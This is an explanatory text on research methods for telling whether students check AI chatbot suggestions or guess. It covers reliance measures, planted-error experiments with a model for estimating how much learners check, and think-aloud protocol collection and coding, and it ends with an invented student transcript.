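# Think-aloud protocols and interaction logs as evidence of whether learners check AI suggestions or guess correctly

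## Why a correct decision about an AI suggestion does not show how it was reached

Students now get answers, edits, hints and code from artificial intelligence (AI) systems, mostly chatbots, and must decide whether to accept, change or reject each suggestion. Some suggestions are wrong. Researchers usually measure how well students cope by counting how often they accept sound suggestions and how often they accept flawed ones. These counts show whether students decided correctly but not whether they checked, because a student who guesses can make the same decisions as one who checks. To tell the two apart, researchers also use think-aloud protocols, which record what people say about a task while working on it or just afterwards, and interaction logs, which are time-stamped records of what people do on screen.

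Suppose four students are each writing a short research proposal about a way of teaching. A chatbot advises all four to support their hypothesis with a learning theory that it has made up, and supplies a reference. All four reject the advice, so a record of their decisions alone would not distinguish them. But they had different reasons. Ruth searched for the theory and the journal and found neither. Ines never doubted that the theory was real, but left it out because it contradicted her argument. Karl was accepting and rejecting suggestions at random to get to the end of the list. Omar had settled on another theory before he opened the chatbot and saw no reason to change. The example adapts an experiment, *Think Before You Accept* by Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in which some students wrote reasons like Ruth's and others wrote reasons like Ines's.

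### Reliance describes outcomes

The usual terms come from research on people who make decisions with machine advice. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting sound suggestions and rejecting flawed ones. *Overreliance* means accepting a flawed suggestion, and *underreliance* means rejecting a sound one.

| | Student accepts | Student rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound suggestion** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
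| **Flawed suggestion** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Ruth, Ines, Karl and Omar all belong in the bottom right cell.

Definitions of appropriate reliance often require more than this table can show. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 papers that measure appropriate reliance. They use a definition that requires a person to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. But the most common measure, used in 16 of the 22 papers, is the accuracy of the final decision, and a person can decide correctly without making that distinction.

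Research on students shows the same gap between how reliance is defined and how it is measured. Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, gave 50 undergraduates 14 Python problems, with chatbot advice that was right on eight and deliberately wrong on six. They define overreliance as accepting flawed recommendations "without verification", and they associate appropriate reliance with critical evaluation. But they measured the share of wrong recommendations that a student followed and the share of all recommendations that she handled correctly. A student who traced a faulty loop line by line, missed the error and accepted the advice therefore counts as overreliant, while one who accepted all 14 recommendations unread would score 57 per cent for appropriate reliance. It is clearer to use the reliance terms only for outcomes and to describe the thinking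 in other words.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to grading people by the table for a different reason, which is that the same conduct can be graded right or wrong depending on luck. In their example, a person who is correct 60 per cent of the time is advised by an AI that is correct 99.999 per cent of the time. Deferring when she is unsure is sensible, but if the AI happens to be wrong, the table classes her decision as overreliance. Fok and Weld call this *outcome-graded* reliance. They prefer a *strategy-graded* version, in which reliance is appropriate if the person accepts advice whenever she can expect the AI to do better than she would. This version is fairer to her, but it still doesn't show whether she examined the suggestion, because a person can defer to a tool on its track record without reading its output.

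### Four routes to a correct decision

Ruth used *active verification*, which means testing a suggestion against knowledge, a source, a calculation or a trial run before deciding on it, so that the result can change the decision. The test does not have to succeed, since someone may check in earnest and still miss the error. For this reason, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of how people deal with false AI answers, separate attempted from successful verification. Active verification therefore also appears in the table's cells for wrong decisions.

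Karl made a *lucky guess*, a correct decision that did not depend on checking the suggestion's content. The term covers more than random choices. A student who accepts whatever the chatbot suggests because it has been right all term makes a lucky guess whenever the suggestion is sound, even if her habit is reasonable.

Ines reached the *right decision for a wrong reason*. She evaluated the suggestion but missed its real flaw. Omar already had a different answer before the suggestion arrived, and he kept it. His case is the reverse of *independent agreement*, in which a learner has already reached the answer that the AI then suggests, so accepting the suggestion is not reliance.

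The cell for accepted sound suggestions is just as mixed. Suppose a chatbot proposes a correct fix to a student's program:

| Route | Rejecting the invented theory | Accepting the correct fix |
|---|---|---|
| Active verification | Searches for the theory and finds no trace of it | Runs the fixed program on a case whose answer she knows |
| Lucky guess | Rejects at random | Accepts because the chatbot is usually right |
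| Right decision for a wrong reason | Rejects because the theory opposes her argument | Accepts because the new code looks tidier |
| Answer already in place | Had chosen another theory | Had found the same fix herself (independent agreement) |

A working test for active verification is whether the decision would have changed if the check had come out differently. Ruth passes because she would have considered using the theory if her search had found it in a respectable journal. Another student might run the same search with her mind made up, glance at the results and reject the theory whatever they were. She would fail the test even though her clicks were the same as Ruth's. Karl also fails, because he made no check that could have come out differently.

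Ines's case is harder because her decision did depend on an evaluation. She would have accepted the theory if it had supported her argument. We therefore also need to ask whether she would have decided differently if the theory had been genuine. She would not have, because she would have rejected a real theory just as quickly if it contradicted her. Nobody can observe what a student would have done in different circumstances, so both questions are standards for judging evidence, not measurements. Real decisions also mix the routes. For example, Omar might have preferred his own theory and also looked up the chatbot's.

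Researchers can detect independent agreement if they record the student's own answer before showing her the AI's. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes access to that first answer, and Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 papers used a procedure like this. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible patterns. One widely used scheme, which Raees and Papangelis credit to Schemmer and colleagues (2023), considers only the patterns in which either the first answer or the advice was right, but not both. Switching from a wrong first answer to correct advice counts towards *relative AI reliance*, and keeping a correct first answer despite wrong advice counts towards *relative self-reliance*.

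This excludes independent agreement but does not separate the other routes to a correct decision. A student who switches to the AI's answer whenever it differs from their own will have perfect relative AI reliance without ever having checked. If Omar's own theory was a good one, he would count as a success of self-reliance, although he noticed nothing wrong with the chatbot's theory.

### Why the route matters to a learner

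A manager who needs a correct figure by noon may not care how the staff arrived at it, but a learner's decision is also practice for later decisions. Most of those will be about other suggestions, and the learner will make some of them without a teacher or a tool at hand.

The four students may fare differently on their next proposal. If the chatbot offers Ines a genuine theory that counts against her argument, her rule will lead her to reject it, even though a good proposal ought to discuss it. Tao and colleagues raise this concern about students who reasoned as she did. Her rule also won't stop her from accepting an invented theory that supports her argument. Karl's result will depend on chance. Omar has shown that he knows a theory, but his decision reveals little about how he treats advice in a field where he knows none. Ruth's search will work again on an invented reference, but she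 would have to read a real one to find out whether the chatbot had misdescribed it.

This concern has a precedent in studies of learning, which have long distinguished good performance with support from learning that remains once the support is gone (Trattner, 2026, *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*). Trattner uses *epistemic transfer* to mean the effect that working with an AI verification tool has on a person's later judgements of new claims without it, compared with another activity such as practising without AI. The claims have to be new because familiar ones would test memory, and the test has to be delayed because an immediate one might pick up a short-lived effect.

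Learners can perform better without learning more. Trattner cites an experiment in high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which unrestricted help from generative AI improved pupils' performance during practice but lowered their later unassisted performance, compared with pupils who had no AI. A version of the tutor with built-in scaffolding largely removed the harm. Trattner warns that results of this kind do not identify engagement as the cause, so they do not show that the pupils who lost out were the ones who accepted answers without checking them. In his view, what a person retains depends on whether the interaction made her perform, rehearse or acquire operations that are useful later, which more activity does not guarantee. The idea that checked decisions teach more than guessed ones is therefore a plausible hypothesis, and testing it requires some way of knowing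 which decisions the learner checked.

### Evidence about outcomes and evidence about the process

*Outcome evidence* is what a learner decided and whether the decision was correct, while *process evidence* is data on what the learner did or thought before deciding. Research on AI advice has far more outcome evidence. Blanchard and colleagues compiled a table of 18 studies, all of which examine reliance. Six examine verification and two examine skepticism, by which they mean recognising that an answer may be inaccurate or need checking. Many of the studies try to make people more skeptical or careful but record only whether reliance changed, so the steps in between remain an assumption. Blanchard and colleagues point out that people may reject an answer without having verified any particular error in it, and may doubt an answer but still rely on it.

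A think-aloud protocol is a recording of what a person says while doing a task (concurrent) or when recalling it just afterwards (retrospective). It can include the reason for a decision. If Ines mutters that this theory goes against her whole point, a researcher learns something that a count of rejections could not show. One long-standing worry is *reactivity*, a change in behaviour caused by measuring it. Karl might start to read the suggestions once he has to talk about them. The other worry concerns *veridicality*, the degree to which a verbal report matches the thinking it describes. People leave things out, and they can come up with a respectable reason afterwards.

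An interaction log is a time-stamped record of actions such as messages, edits, pastes, test runs and opened sources. The software records these while students work as usual, so researchers can study hundreds of students over a whole term without observing them in person. Ruth's search would appear in such a log if it covered her browser, but her reason for searching and anything she checked in her head would not. Researchers therefore have to use a *log indicator*, a rule that turns recorded events into a claim about thinking. For example, "ran the code before accepting it" might serve as an indicator of verification, but a student who runs the code and ignores the output also meets that criterion.

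Educational testing faced the same problem long before chatbots. A pupil can get a mathematics item right by reasoning about it or by applying a memorised procedure that happens to fit, and the score is the same. Testing specialists therefore define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use. Anyone who interprets the score as a sign of mathematical reasoning needs evidence that pupils reasoned, which is called evidence based on *response processes*. Padilla and Benítez (2014), in *Validity evidence based on response processes*, trace the interest in how people arrive at their responses back to the origin of validity as an idea. The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the joint guidance of three American professional bodies in education, psychology and measurement, lists response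 processes as one of five sources of validity evidence.

Not every interpretation of a score requires evidence of how the student reached her answers. If a score is used only to show that a pupil can solve a type of problem, and several methods lead to the solution, it doesn't matter which one she used. Similarly, a student's decisions about AI suggestions and an answer key are enough to establish that she made eleven correct decisions out of fourteen. But the claim that she checks what the chatbot tells her is about her response processes, so it requires evidence of how she made those decisions.

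Process evidence also needs validating, and in *Process and Product in Computer-Based Assessments*, Zumbo, Maddox and Care think the field has neglected this. Following Ercikan and colleagues (2020), they treat think-aloud protocols and log files as "traces of processes" rather than the processes themselves, and they caution that this is easy to forget because digital records look precise. Much log data is a by-product of software that was not designed to measure thinking. They give the example of response time, which can vary with disability and neurodiversity. A student who spends forty seconds on a suggestion may be reading the reference or looking at a phone, and a student with dyslexia may need that long to read the suggestion once.

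## What experiments with planted errors can show from accept and reject decisions alone

Researchers can mark a learner's decision about an AI suggestion right or wrong only if they know whether the suggestion was sound. Many therefore prepare the suggestions themselves and deliberately put a mistake, called a *planted error*, into some of them. By counting how often learners accept the sound suggestions and the flawed ones, researchers can work out whether a group tells them apart better than chance. With further assumptions, they can also estimate how much the group checked, but not which suggestions anyone checked.

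### Fifty students and fourteen suggestions

The programming experiment by Pitts and colleagues is a typical example. The 50 participants were undergraduates who were taking computing courses, knew some Python and received extra credit for taking part. The researchers wrote the chatbot's 14 recommendations in advance and shuffled the order of the problems. Six recommendations were misleading and contained either a logical error, such as a wrong loop condition, or a syntax error, such as a missing parenthesis. Students could also ask the chatbot questions, which a live language model answered. The analysis does not use these exchanges, though they might have served as process evidence.

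Each student received a score for overreliance (out of the six misleading recommendations), underreliance (out of the eight helpful ones) and appropriate reliance (out of all 14). Any two of the scores determine the third. A student who follows two misleading recommendations and rejects a helpful one makes three mistakes in 14 decisions, so her appropriate reliance is 11 out of 14, or 79 per cent.

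Pitts and colleagues then correlated these scores with questionnaires that the students filled in before and after the task:

| Questionnaire measure | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming literacy (before) | 0.37 | not significant | −0.44 |
| Need for cognition, a liking for effortful thinking (before) | 0.37 | not significant | −0.31 |
| Confidence in own programming (before) | 0.33 | not significant | −0.31 |
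| Self-rated care in deciding (after) | 0.31 | −0.27 (p = 0.063) | not significant |
| Self-rated overreliance (after) | not reported | 0.36 | not significant |
| Trust in the chatbot (after) | −0.30 | 0.44 | not significant |
| Satisfaction with the chatbot (after) | −0.29 | 0.35 | not significant |

Pitts and colleagues take a high appropriate reliance score as a sign of "thoughtful evaluation". Citing earlier studies, they write that need for cognition makes students "actively scrutinize rather than passively accept AI suggestions", but they did not observe whether their own students did this. Their only process data are the students' self-ratings after the task, on items such as whether they considered recommendations carefully and whether they verified answers against what they knew. Self-rated care accounts for about a tenth of the variation in appropriate reliance. Each rating covers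 the whole session, so it can't be linked to a particular decision. A student may also have rated herself careful because she noticed that she had caught some errors.

The correlations fit the scrutiny account badly. Scrutiny should above all have led students to follow fewer of the misleading recommendations. Students who scored higher on need for cognition, programming literacy or confidence accepted more of the good advice (less underreliance), but there was no clear sign that they rejected more of the bad (less overreliance). Perhaps they recognised sound code because they could have written it themselves, which is closer to independent agreement than to checking. However, the experiment was a pilot and could easily have missed a modest link with overreliance, because each overreliance score rests on six decisions, and with 50 students a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically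 significant.

### What guessing would score

A student who accepts all 14 recommendations without reading them scores 57 per cent, one who rejects them all scores 43 per cent, and one who flips a coin for each averages 50 per cent. More generally, a student who accepts each recommendation with the same probability *a* can expect a score of (6 + 2*a*)/14. The right benchmark for this design is 57 per cent, not 50, because 57 is the highest average that students can reach without telling good recommendations from bad. Pitts and colleagues report correlations but no average scores, so readers cannot compare the students' results with this benchmark.

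Individual guessers can do much better than the average. A student who makes 14 decisions by coin flip has about a 2.9 per cent chance of getting 11 or more right (470 of the 16,384 possible outcomes). If all 50 students had flipped coins, we would expect 1.4 of them to score 79 per cent or higher, and the chance of at least one doing so would be about three in four. A teacher who chose the top scorer as a model of careful checking might therefore have chosen a guesser such as Karl.

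### Accuracy can rise because people accept more

The arithmetic changes with the quality of the AI. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work it out for any yes-or-no task. Let *p* be the share of suggestions that are sound and *A* the share that a person accepts. If she cannot tell sound from flawed, she accepts both kinds at the same rate, and her expected accuracy is

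*Ap* + (1 − *A*)(1 − *p*) = (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)*A*.

If a person accepts suggestions at random and the AI is right more than half the time, their expected accuracy rises steadily with the share they accept, *A*. With an AI that is right 70 per cent of the time, accepting half the suggestions gives an expected accuracy of 50 per cent, and accepting 90 per cent of them gives 66 per cent. A course that only made students more trusting would therefore look successful if its designers measured accuracy. In the experiment by Pitts and colleagues, where 57 per cent of the advice was sound, going from accepting nothing to accepting everything would raise expected accuracy by only 14 percentage points. With a chatbot that is right 90 per cent of the time, the same change would raise it by 80 points.

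The same rise in accuracy can also come from opposite changes in behaviour. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine people who accept at random half the suggestions of the AI, which is right 70 per cent of the time. They then imagine two kinds of explanation that each raise people's accuracy from 50 to 60 per cent. With the first, people accept only 30 per cent of the suggestions, all of them correct, so they avoid every error but reject much of the correct advice. With the second, they accept 90 per cent of the suggestions, including every wrong one, and reject only correct advice.

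*Discrimination*, the rate at which people accept sound suggestions minus the rate at which they accept flawed ones, is 43 points for the cautious group and minus 14 for the trusting one. It averages zero for people who accept at random, however many suggestions they accept. Schoeffer and colleagues propose a different measure, which places a person's accuracy on a scale from the worst (0) to the best (1) possible at that person's acceptance rate. But this score still depends on how much people accept as well as how well they choose. With the 70 per cent AI, a random accepter scores 0.5 if she accepts half the suggestions and 0.3 if she accepts 70 per cent.

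Real participants sometimes accept flawed advice as readily as sound advice. In one experiment that Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed, people saw fixed explanations of an AI's advice and accepted 86 per cent of it. They were right 61.5 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 62.5 per cent that the formula gives for people who accept at random at that rate. More than two-thirds of their rejections were of sound advice, because most of the advice was sound.

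### From discrimination to an estimate of checking

A simple model connects discrimination with checking. Assume that learners check a share *v* of the suggestions and that their checks never fail, so they accept every sound suggestion they check and reject every flawed one. They guess about the rest and accept each with probability *a*. The acceptance rates are then

sound suggestions: *v* + (1 − *v*)*a*

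flawed suggestions: (1 − *v*)*a*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *v*, so under these assumptions discrimination equals the share of suggestions that learners checked. Schoeffer and colleagues' formula for people who cannot tell correct suggestions from wrong ones describes the case where *v* is zero.

Suppose that 50 students take a test like the one above, which gives 400 decisions about sound suggestions and 300 about flawed ones. They accept 85 per cent of the sound suggestions and 45 per cent of the flawed ones. Discrimination is 40 points, so *v* is 40 per cent, and *a* works out at 75 per cent. The model then divides the decisions like this:

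| | Sound suggestions | Flawed suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Checked | 160 accepted | 120 rejected |
| Guessed, and right | 180 accepted | 45 rejected |
| Guessed, and wrong | 60 rejected | 135 accepted |

The students made 505 correct decisions out of 700, or 72 per cent. By this estimate, 225 of those were lucky guesses. Lucky guesses make up more than half of the correct acceptances but only about a quarter of the correct rejections, because students who usually accept will be right by luck mainly when the suggestion is sound. So in a group that accepts readily, a correct rejection is better evidence of checking than a correct acceptance.

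All of this depends on the assumptions, and real learners break each of them.

Students can check a suggestion and still miss an error in it. If they accept every sound suggestion they check but miss three errors in ten, discrimination is 0.7 times *v*, so a group that checks 60 per cent of its suggestions looks like one that checks 42 per cent without missing any errors. Students who don't know enough to tell flawed code from sound code may examine every line and still accept both equally often, which makes their discrimination zero.

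The model also assumes that students who guess are equally likely to accept sound and flawed suggestions. This may not hold if the two look different. Researchers who write flawed suggestions by hand, for example, might make them shorter, vaguer or clumsier than the sound ones. If students who check nothing accept 80 per cent of the sound suggestions and 40 per cent of the flawed ones because of how they are written, discrimination is 40 points, the same as in the example above.

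Students may also check flawed suggestions more often than sound ones, since they are more likely to check a suggestion that looks odd. Suppose they check 20 per cent of the sound suggestions and 60 per cent of the flawed ones, and accept 75 per cent of those they don't check. Discrimination is then 50 points, although they checked only 37 per cent of all suggestions.

Finally, the model assumes that students either check or guess. A student who already knows the answer accepts the sound suggestion and rejects the flawed one as reliably as a perfect checker, so *v* includes what students knew beforehand. Decisions made for a wrong reason can count as either checking or guessing. Ines's rule of rejecting whatever contradicts her argument counts as guessing if the planted errors are as likely to support the students' arguments as to oppose them. If every invented theory in an experiment opposes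 those arguments, her rule is indistinguishable from perfect checking.

Failed checks lower the estimate and surface cues usually raise it, so discrimination sets neither a minimum nor a maximum on how much learners check. Researchers can reduce some of these problems by matching sound and flawed suggestions for length and tone. They can also ask people who know nothing about the subject to sort the suggestions. If those people can pick out the flawed ones, the wording reveals the errors.

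Even if every assumption held, *v* would describe only the group. Students can check at different rates, because the group's discrimination is the average of those rates. For a single student given eight sound and six flawed suggestions, the standard error in the example is about 24 percentage points, so a student who checks 40 per cent of the time could easily appear to check 10 or 70 per cent. A longer test would narrow this range but wouldn't show which suggestions she had checked. In the example, the students checked 160 of the 340 sound suggestions they accepted, so judging from the decisions alone, each of those acceptances has the same 47 per cent chance of resting on a check. To identify which acceptances are more likely to rest on a check, researchers need to record something else about each one, such as the time it took.

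### Accepting too often, or accepting the wrong suggestions

The usual way of talking about reliance doesn't separate how often people take the AI's answer from how well they choose when to take it. This leads to a contradiction, which Guo and colleagues describe at the start of *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. People who receive AI advice often do better than they would alone but worse than the AI would alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little. But when researchers look at where the mistakes come from, they often find people accepting wrong advice, which they call overreliance.

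Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the share of her initial disagreements with the AI in which she ends up with its answer. They compare her with an ideally rational person who has the same information. Suppose that a student's first answer differs from the AI's on 20 questions, and that the AI is right on 12 of these and the student on eight. Always following the AI would give 12 correct answers, more than the eight from never following it. For simplicity, assume that the ideally rational person could always tell who was right and would get all 20.

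The student switches to the AI's answer 15 times, on ten of the 12 questions where the AI is right and five of the eight where she was right, and ends up with 13 correct answers. An ideal judge would get all 20 right, but one who had to switch exactly 15 times would get 17, because three of the switches would replace right answers with wrong ones. The student's *reliance loss* is the three answers lost by switching too often (20 minus 17), and her *discrimination loss* is the four lost by switching on the wrong questions (17 minus 13). Guo and colleagues divide each loss by eight, the difference between the ideal judge's 20 correct answers and the 12 that someone would get by always following the AI, which gives 0.375 and 0.5.

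A student can have a low discrimination loss without checking the AI's suggestions. If she switches to the AI's answer on all 20 questions and gets 12 right, an ideal judge who had to switch every time would also get 12. Her discrimination loss is therefore zero, and her whole shortfall counts as reliance loss, although she did not choose which answers to accept. Measuring discrimination as the difference between two acceptance rates avoids this problem. She would also score zero on that measure, but there zero means that she made no distinction.

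Bansal and colleagues ran an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and found that explaining the AI's answers did not help people. They suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the experiment, separating how much people relied on the AI from which questions they relied on it for. People did rely on it more than was ideal, but this did them almost no harm. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions. If students behaved the same way, a general warning to trust the chatbot less would do little for them, and they would need help judging particular answers. The reanalysis doesn't show why people chose badly. They may have checked and failed, or not checked at all, and Guo and colleagues add that a person can misjudge either the AI's chances of being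 right or their own.

Some tasks give people little chance to show good judgement. In another of the reanalysed experiments, people had to spot fake hotel reviews, and always following the AI would have beaten the participants' performance in every condition Guo and colleagues analysed. Even an ideal judge would have gained little from also considering the human answers.

### Asking for the learner's own answer first

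To calculate these losses, researchers need the answer each person gave before seeing the advice. With these first answers, they can also identify people who had reached the AI's answer on their own. Suppose that 100 students see a correct fix to a program and 85 accept it. If 60 of those 85 had already found the fix, only 25 of the other 40 students took it from the AI. The guessing model would have treated the 60 as perfect checkers. Researchers can also identify students who accepted a planted error because they had already made the same mistake.

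However, leaving out the cases of agreement creates a new difficulty. Students who disagree with a sound suggestion got the problem wrong, while most of those who disagree with a flawed one may have got it right. Comparing the two acceptance rates then compares struggling students with competent ones, so the difference no longer cleanly measures how well students tell sound suggestions from flawed ones.

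Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice may also change what they do with it. Fogliato and colleagues asked participants to judge whether a defendant would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction straight away, and others gave their own judgement first and could then revise it. The two groups did not clearly differ in accuracy. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that those who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Schoeffer and colleagues report a similar pattern in an image classification experiment. Those who answered first accepted less of the AI's advice, which brought their acceptance rate closer to the AI's accuracy of 59 per cent, but they made fewer correct decisions overall. One possible reason is that people become attached to an answer once they have given it.

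In both experiments, answering first seems to have brought the amount people relied on the AI closer to a suitable level, without making them better at choosing when to rely on it. Neither experiment involved students learning a subject, and the effects may differ for them. A student who has just worked through a problem has something to compare the suggestion with, but she did that work because the researcher asked her to. At home she might have asked the chatbot before trying anything. Results from answer-first experiments therefore describe learners who have already committed to an answer.

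A control group that works without AI avoids the interference and shows how many people would have been right on their own, but not which ones.

### Following faulty answers to a reasoning test

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used such a control group in the first of three experiments with planted errors. Participants solved seven puzzles from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot on each question. The chatbot had hidden instructions to give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short, confident explanation.

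When people opened the chat, which they did on slightly more than half of the questions, they adopted 92.7 per cent of the chatbot's correct answers and 79.8 per cent of its faulty ones. People who worked alone got 45.8 per cent of the questions right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right where it was set to be correct and 31.5 per cent right where it was set to be wrong. Shaw and Nave call this pattern the behavioural signature of "cognitive surrender", by which they mean adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny.

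People's accuracy rose and fell with the chatbot's, but this outcome doesn't show whether they checked its answers. Discrimination was 13 points, which under the guessing model would mean that people checked about one answer in eight. That estimate is doubtful because the faulty answers were ones that people tend to reach unaided. Shaw and Nave did not ask for a first answer, so someone who had already reached the faulty answer before seeing the chatbot give it counts as having followed faulty advice.

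The control group allows a rough estimate of how much this matters. The faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 points over all questions, and people opened the chat on 52.8 per cent of them. If the chatbot had no effect where the chat stayed closed, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points where people opened it. Out of every 100 questions where they opened it, people adopted the faulty answer on about 80, but it replaced a correct answer on only about 27, because they would have been wrong on most of the others anyway. The same calculation for correct advice suggests that people would have got about half of the answers they adopted right without help. Neither result shows that anyone checked the advice, but the proportion of answers followed greatly exaggerates how often the chatbot changed the outcome.

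In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each question whether they were right. They adopted 92 per cent of the chatbot's correct answers and 58 per cent of its faulty ones, compared with 88 and 80 per cent in the group without payment or feedback. Discrimination, the gap between the two rates, rose from about 8 points to 34.5. A general loss of trust can't explain this, because it would have lowered both rates, and people followed correct advice slightly more often. Shaw and Nave see the change as a sign that people were thinking more carefully. That may well be right, but they may have been thinking more about the puzzles than about the chatbot's answers. Each participant also had one question without the chatbot, and accuracy on it was 64 per cent with payment and feedback, compared with 42 per cent without. People who solve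 more of the puzzles themselves will reject more of the faulty answers because they already have a better one. Follow rates alone can't show whether they did this or found the mistake by reading the chatbot's explanation.

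## How think-aloud protocols are collected and coded

Thinking aloud can sometimes reveal whether someone who rejected a chatbot's faulty answer had solved the problem herself or found the mistake in the answer. Researchers divide the transcript into short pieces and give each a code such as "check" or "guess". The value of the codes depends on what people can say about their own thinking, and psychologists disagree about that.

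### What people can put into words

The standard theory of think-aloud protocols comes from *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980). It distinguishes short-term memory, which holds the few things a person is attending to, from long-term memory, whose contents she must retrieve before she can talk about them. A person thinking aloud voices part of what is in her short-term memory at that moment. She cannot report a step in her thinking that never passed through short-term memory.

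Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in her head has to hold intermediate results such as 315 in mind, and she can say them aloud. Someone who adds 3 and 4 remembers the answer, so she has no steps to report. Recognising a familiar word or face also leaves no steps to report, and practice leaves fewer to report in other tasks. An experienced programmer may therefore spot a faulty loop at a glance and have less to say about it than a beginner who traces it line by line.

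Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalisation by how much extra work the speaker has to do. At Level 1, she says words already in her mind, as when she mutters a sum, and Ericsson and Simon expect this to leave her thinking unchanged. At Level 2, she has to put something wordless, such as the shape of a graph, into words, which may slow her down. At Level 3, she has to select, infer or explain. A learner who must give a reason for accepting each AI suggestion is working at Level 3, and having to find reasons may change how she decides.

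A plain instruction to think aloud is meant to keep people at Levels 1 and 2, but Ericsson and Simon observe that people who are not asked for reasons generally don't give any. A coder looking for checks therefore can't rely on the word "because" and has to recognise a check from its content, such as the learner comparing two figures or naming a source.

Researchers can also ask for the report afterwards. If they ask at once, some of the thinking is still in short-term memory. If they wait, the learner has to retrieve it, and she may confuse suggestions if she has just judged a dozen similar ones. Ericsson and Simon advise asking what the person remembers about a particular case. A general question such as "How did you do these tasks?" may lead her to make up a theory about herself, perhaps based on how she thinks the tasks should be done.

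The wording of a follow-up question also affects how reliable the answer is. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a student compared an AI suggestion with her lecture notes. Asking "Did you compare it with your notes?" gives the weakest evidence, because she can say yes without remembering anything. Asking "Did you compare it with anything, and if so, what?" is better, but she can still tell what the researcher is hoping for. The evidence is strongest when she mentions the notes without being asked either question.

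### From the session to the transcript

A session starts by asking the learner to talk, without specifying a topic. "Say whatever goes through your mind while you work" is suitable, but "Tell me how you check the chatbot's suggestions" implies that the learner ought to check them. Anjara, Janik and colleagues (2023), in *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols*, chose the method to avoid such priming. They asked ten oncologists to think aloud about an AI system that predicts whether lung cancer will return and explains its predictions. They also asked the doctors five either-or questions, such as whether the system was misleading or clear. Answers to such questions are weaker evidence of what the doctors were thinking, for the reason Ericsson and Simon give.

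Next the learner practises on an unrelated task, such as an anagram, until she is used to talking while she works. The practice can influence her if the researcher demonstrates a good performance. Kolomitro, MacKenzie and colleagues (2020), in *Problem‐solving strategies used in anatomical multiple‐choice questions*, used a practice activity partly to show students how deep their answers should be. A student who has heard a demonstration full of careful comparisons may make more of them herself.

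During the task, the researcher says very little beyond a short reminder when the learner falls silent. In *A Pilot Study Conducting Online Think Aloud Qualitative Method during Social Distancing*, Alhejaili, Wharrad and Windle (2022) ran sessions by video call with seven people, four of them nursing interns, who looked up evidence for nine clinical decisions. When one participant had been silent for 40 seconds, the researcher said "Keep on talking". This wording is neutral, unlike "What are you checking?" But a learner may judge a chatbot's suggestion in only ten seconds, so a reminder after 40 seconds would come too late.

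The recording should capture voice and screen together so that the coder can tell which suggestion a remark refers to and whether the learner made it before or after deciding. Alhejaili and colleagues had participants share their screens, and had to rearrange one session when a participant joined on a smartphone. In another session, the connection failed for 20 seconds. A coder with only the audio could mistake such a gap for the learner's silence.

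The transcriber should keep half-finished words, sounds such as "hm", and pauses, noting how long each pause lasts. The researchers then divide the transcript into segments, usually one idea each, and code them.

### Coding an invented transcript

The following scheme has five codes:

| Code | When the coder uses it |
|---|---|
| Check with a stated criterion | The learner compares the suggestion with a figure, rule, source or test result that she names |
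| Recognition from prior knowledge | She says that she already knows the point or has met it before |
| Endorsement without a reason | She approves of the suggestion but gives no grounds |
| Admitted guess | She says that she doesn't know and is picking an answer |
| Silence | She says nothing for five seconds or longer |

Lena, an invented statistics student, asks a chatbot to describe a sample of five measurements: 4, 6, 6, 8 and 16. The chatbot makes five correct statements, and she accepts each one.

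| Time | What Lena says or does | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 0:03 | "The mean is eight." | Reading aloud, no code |
| 0:06 | "Four, ten, sixteen, twenty-four, forty. Forty over five, eight. Yes." | Check with a stated criterion |
| 0:19 | "Median six. Yeah, it looks right." | Endorsement without a reason |
| 0:24 | "Skewed to the right. That's when the mean's bigger, we had that last week." | Recognition from prior knowledge |
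| 0:33 | "Standard deviation, four point seven." | Reading aloud, no code |
| 0:36 | Says nothing for 15 seconds; the researcher reminds her to keep talking | Silence |
| 0:52 | "No idea how you get that. I'll just say yes." | Admitted guess |
| 0:58 | "Better to report the median than the mean." | Reading aloud, no code |
| 1:02 | Says nothing for eight seconds, then clicks "accept" | Silence |

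Lena scores five out of five on her decisions, but her talk contains a clear check only for the mean. She accepted the standard deviation on a lucky guess. It's harder to say how she decided on the other three. The median is the middle number of the list, so she may have seen at once that it was six. During her last silence, she may have been thinking about the outlying 16 or about something unrelated to the task.

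Two careful coders could disagree about whether her remark on skewness is a check. It might be one, because she mentions a criterion, that the mean is bigger. But she doesn't say she compared the mean, 8, with the median, 6, so she may only have been remembering the criterion. The coders need a written rule for such cases, for example that a remark counts as a check only if the learner applies the criterion to the suggestion in front of her.

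Coders also need a rule for combining several segments into one code for each decision. Lena's 15 seconds of silence and her admission that she had no idea both concern the standard deviation. It seems sensible to base the code on her admission, although she may have spent the silence trying to work out the figure.

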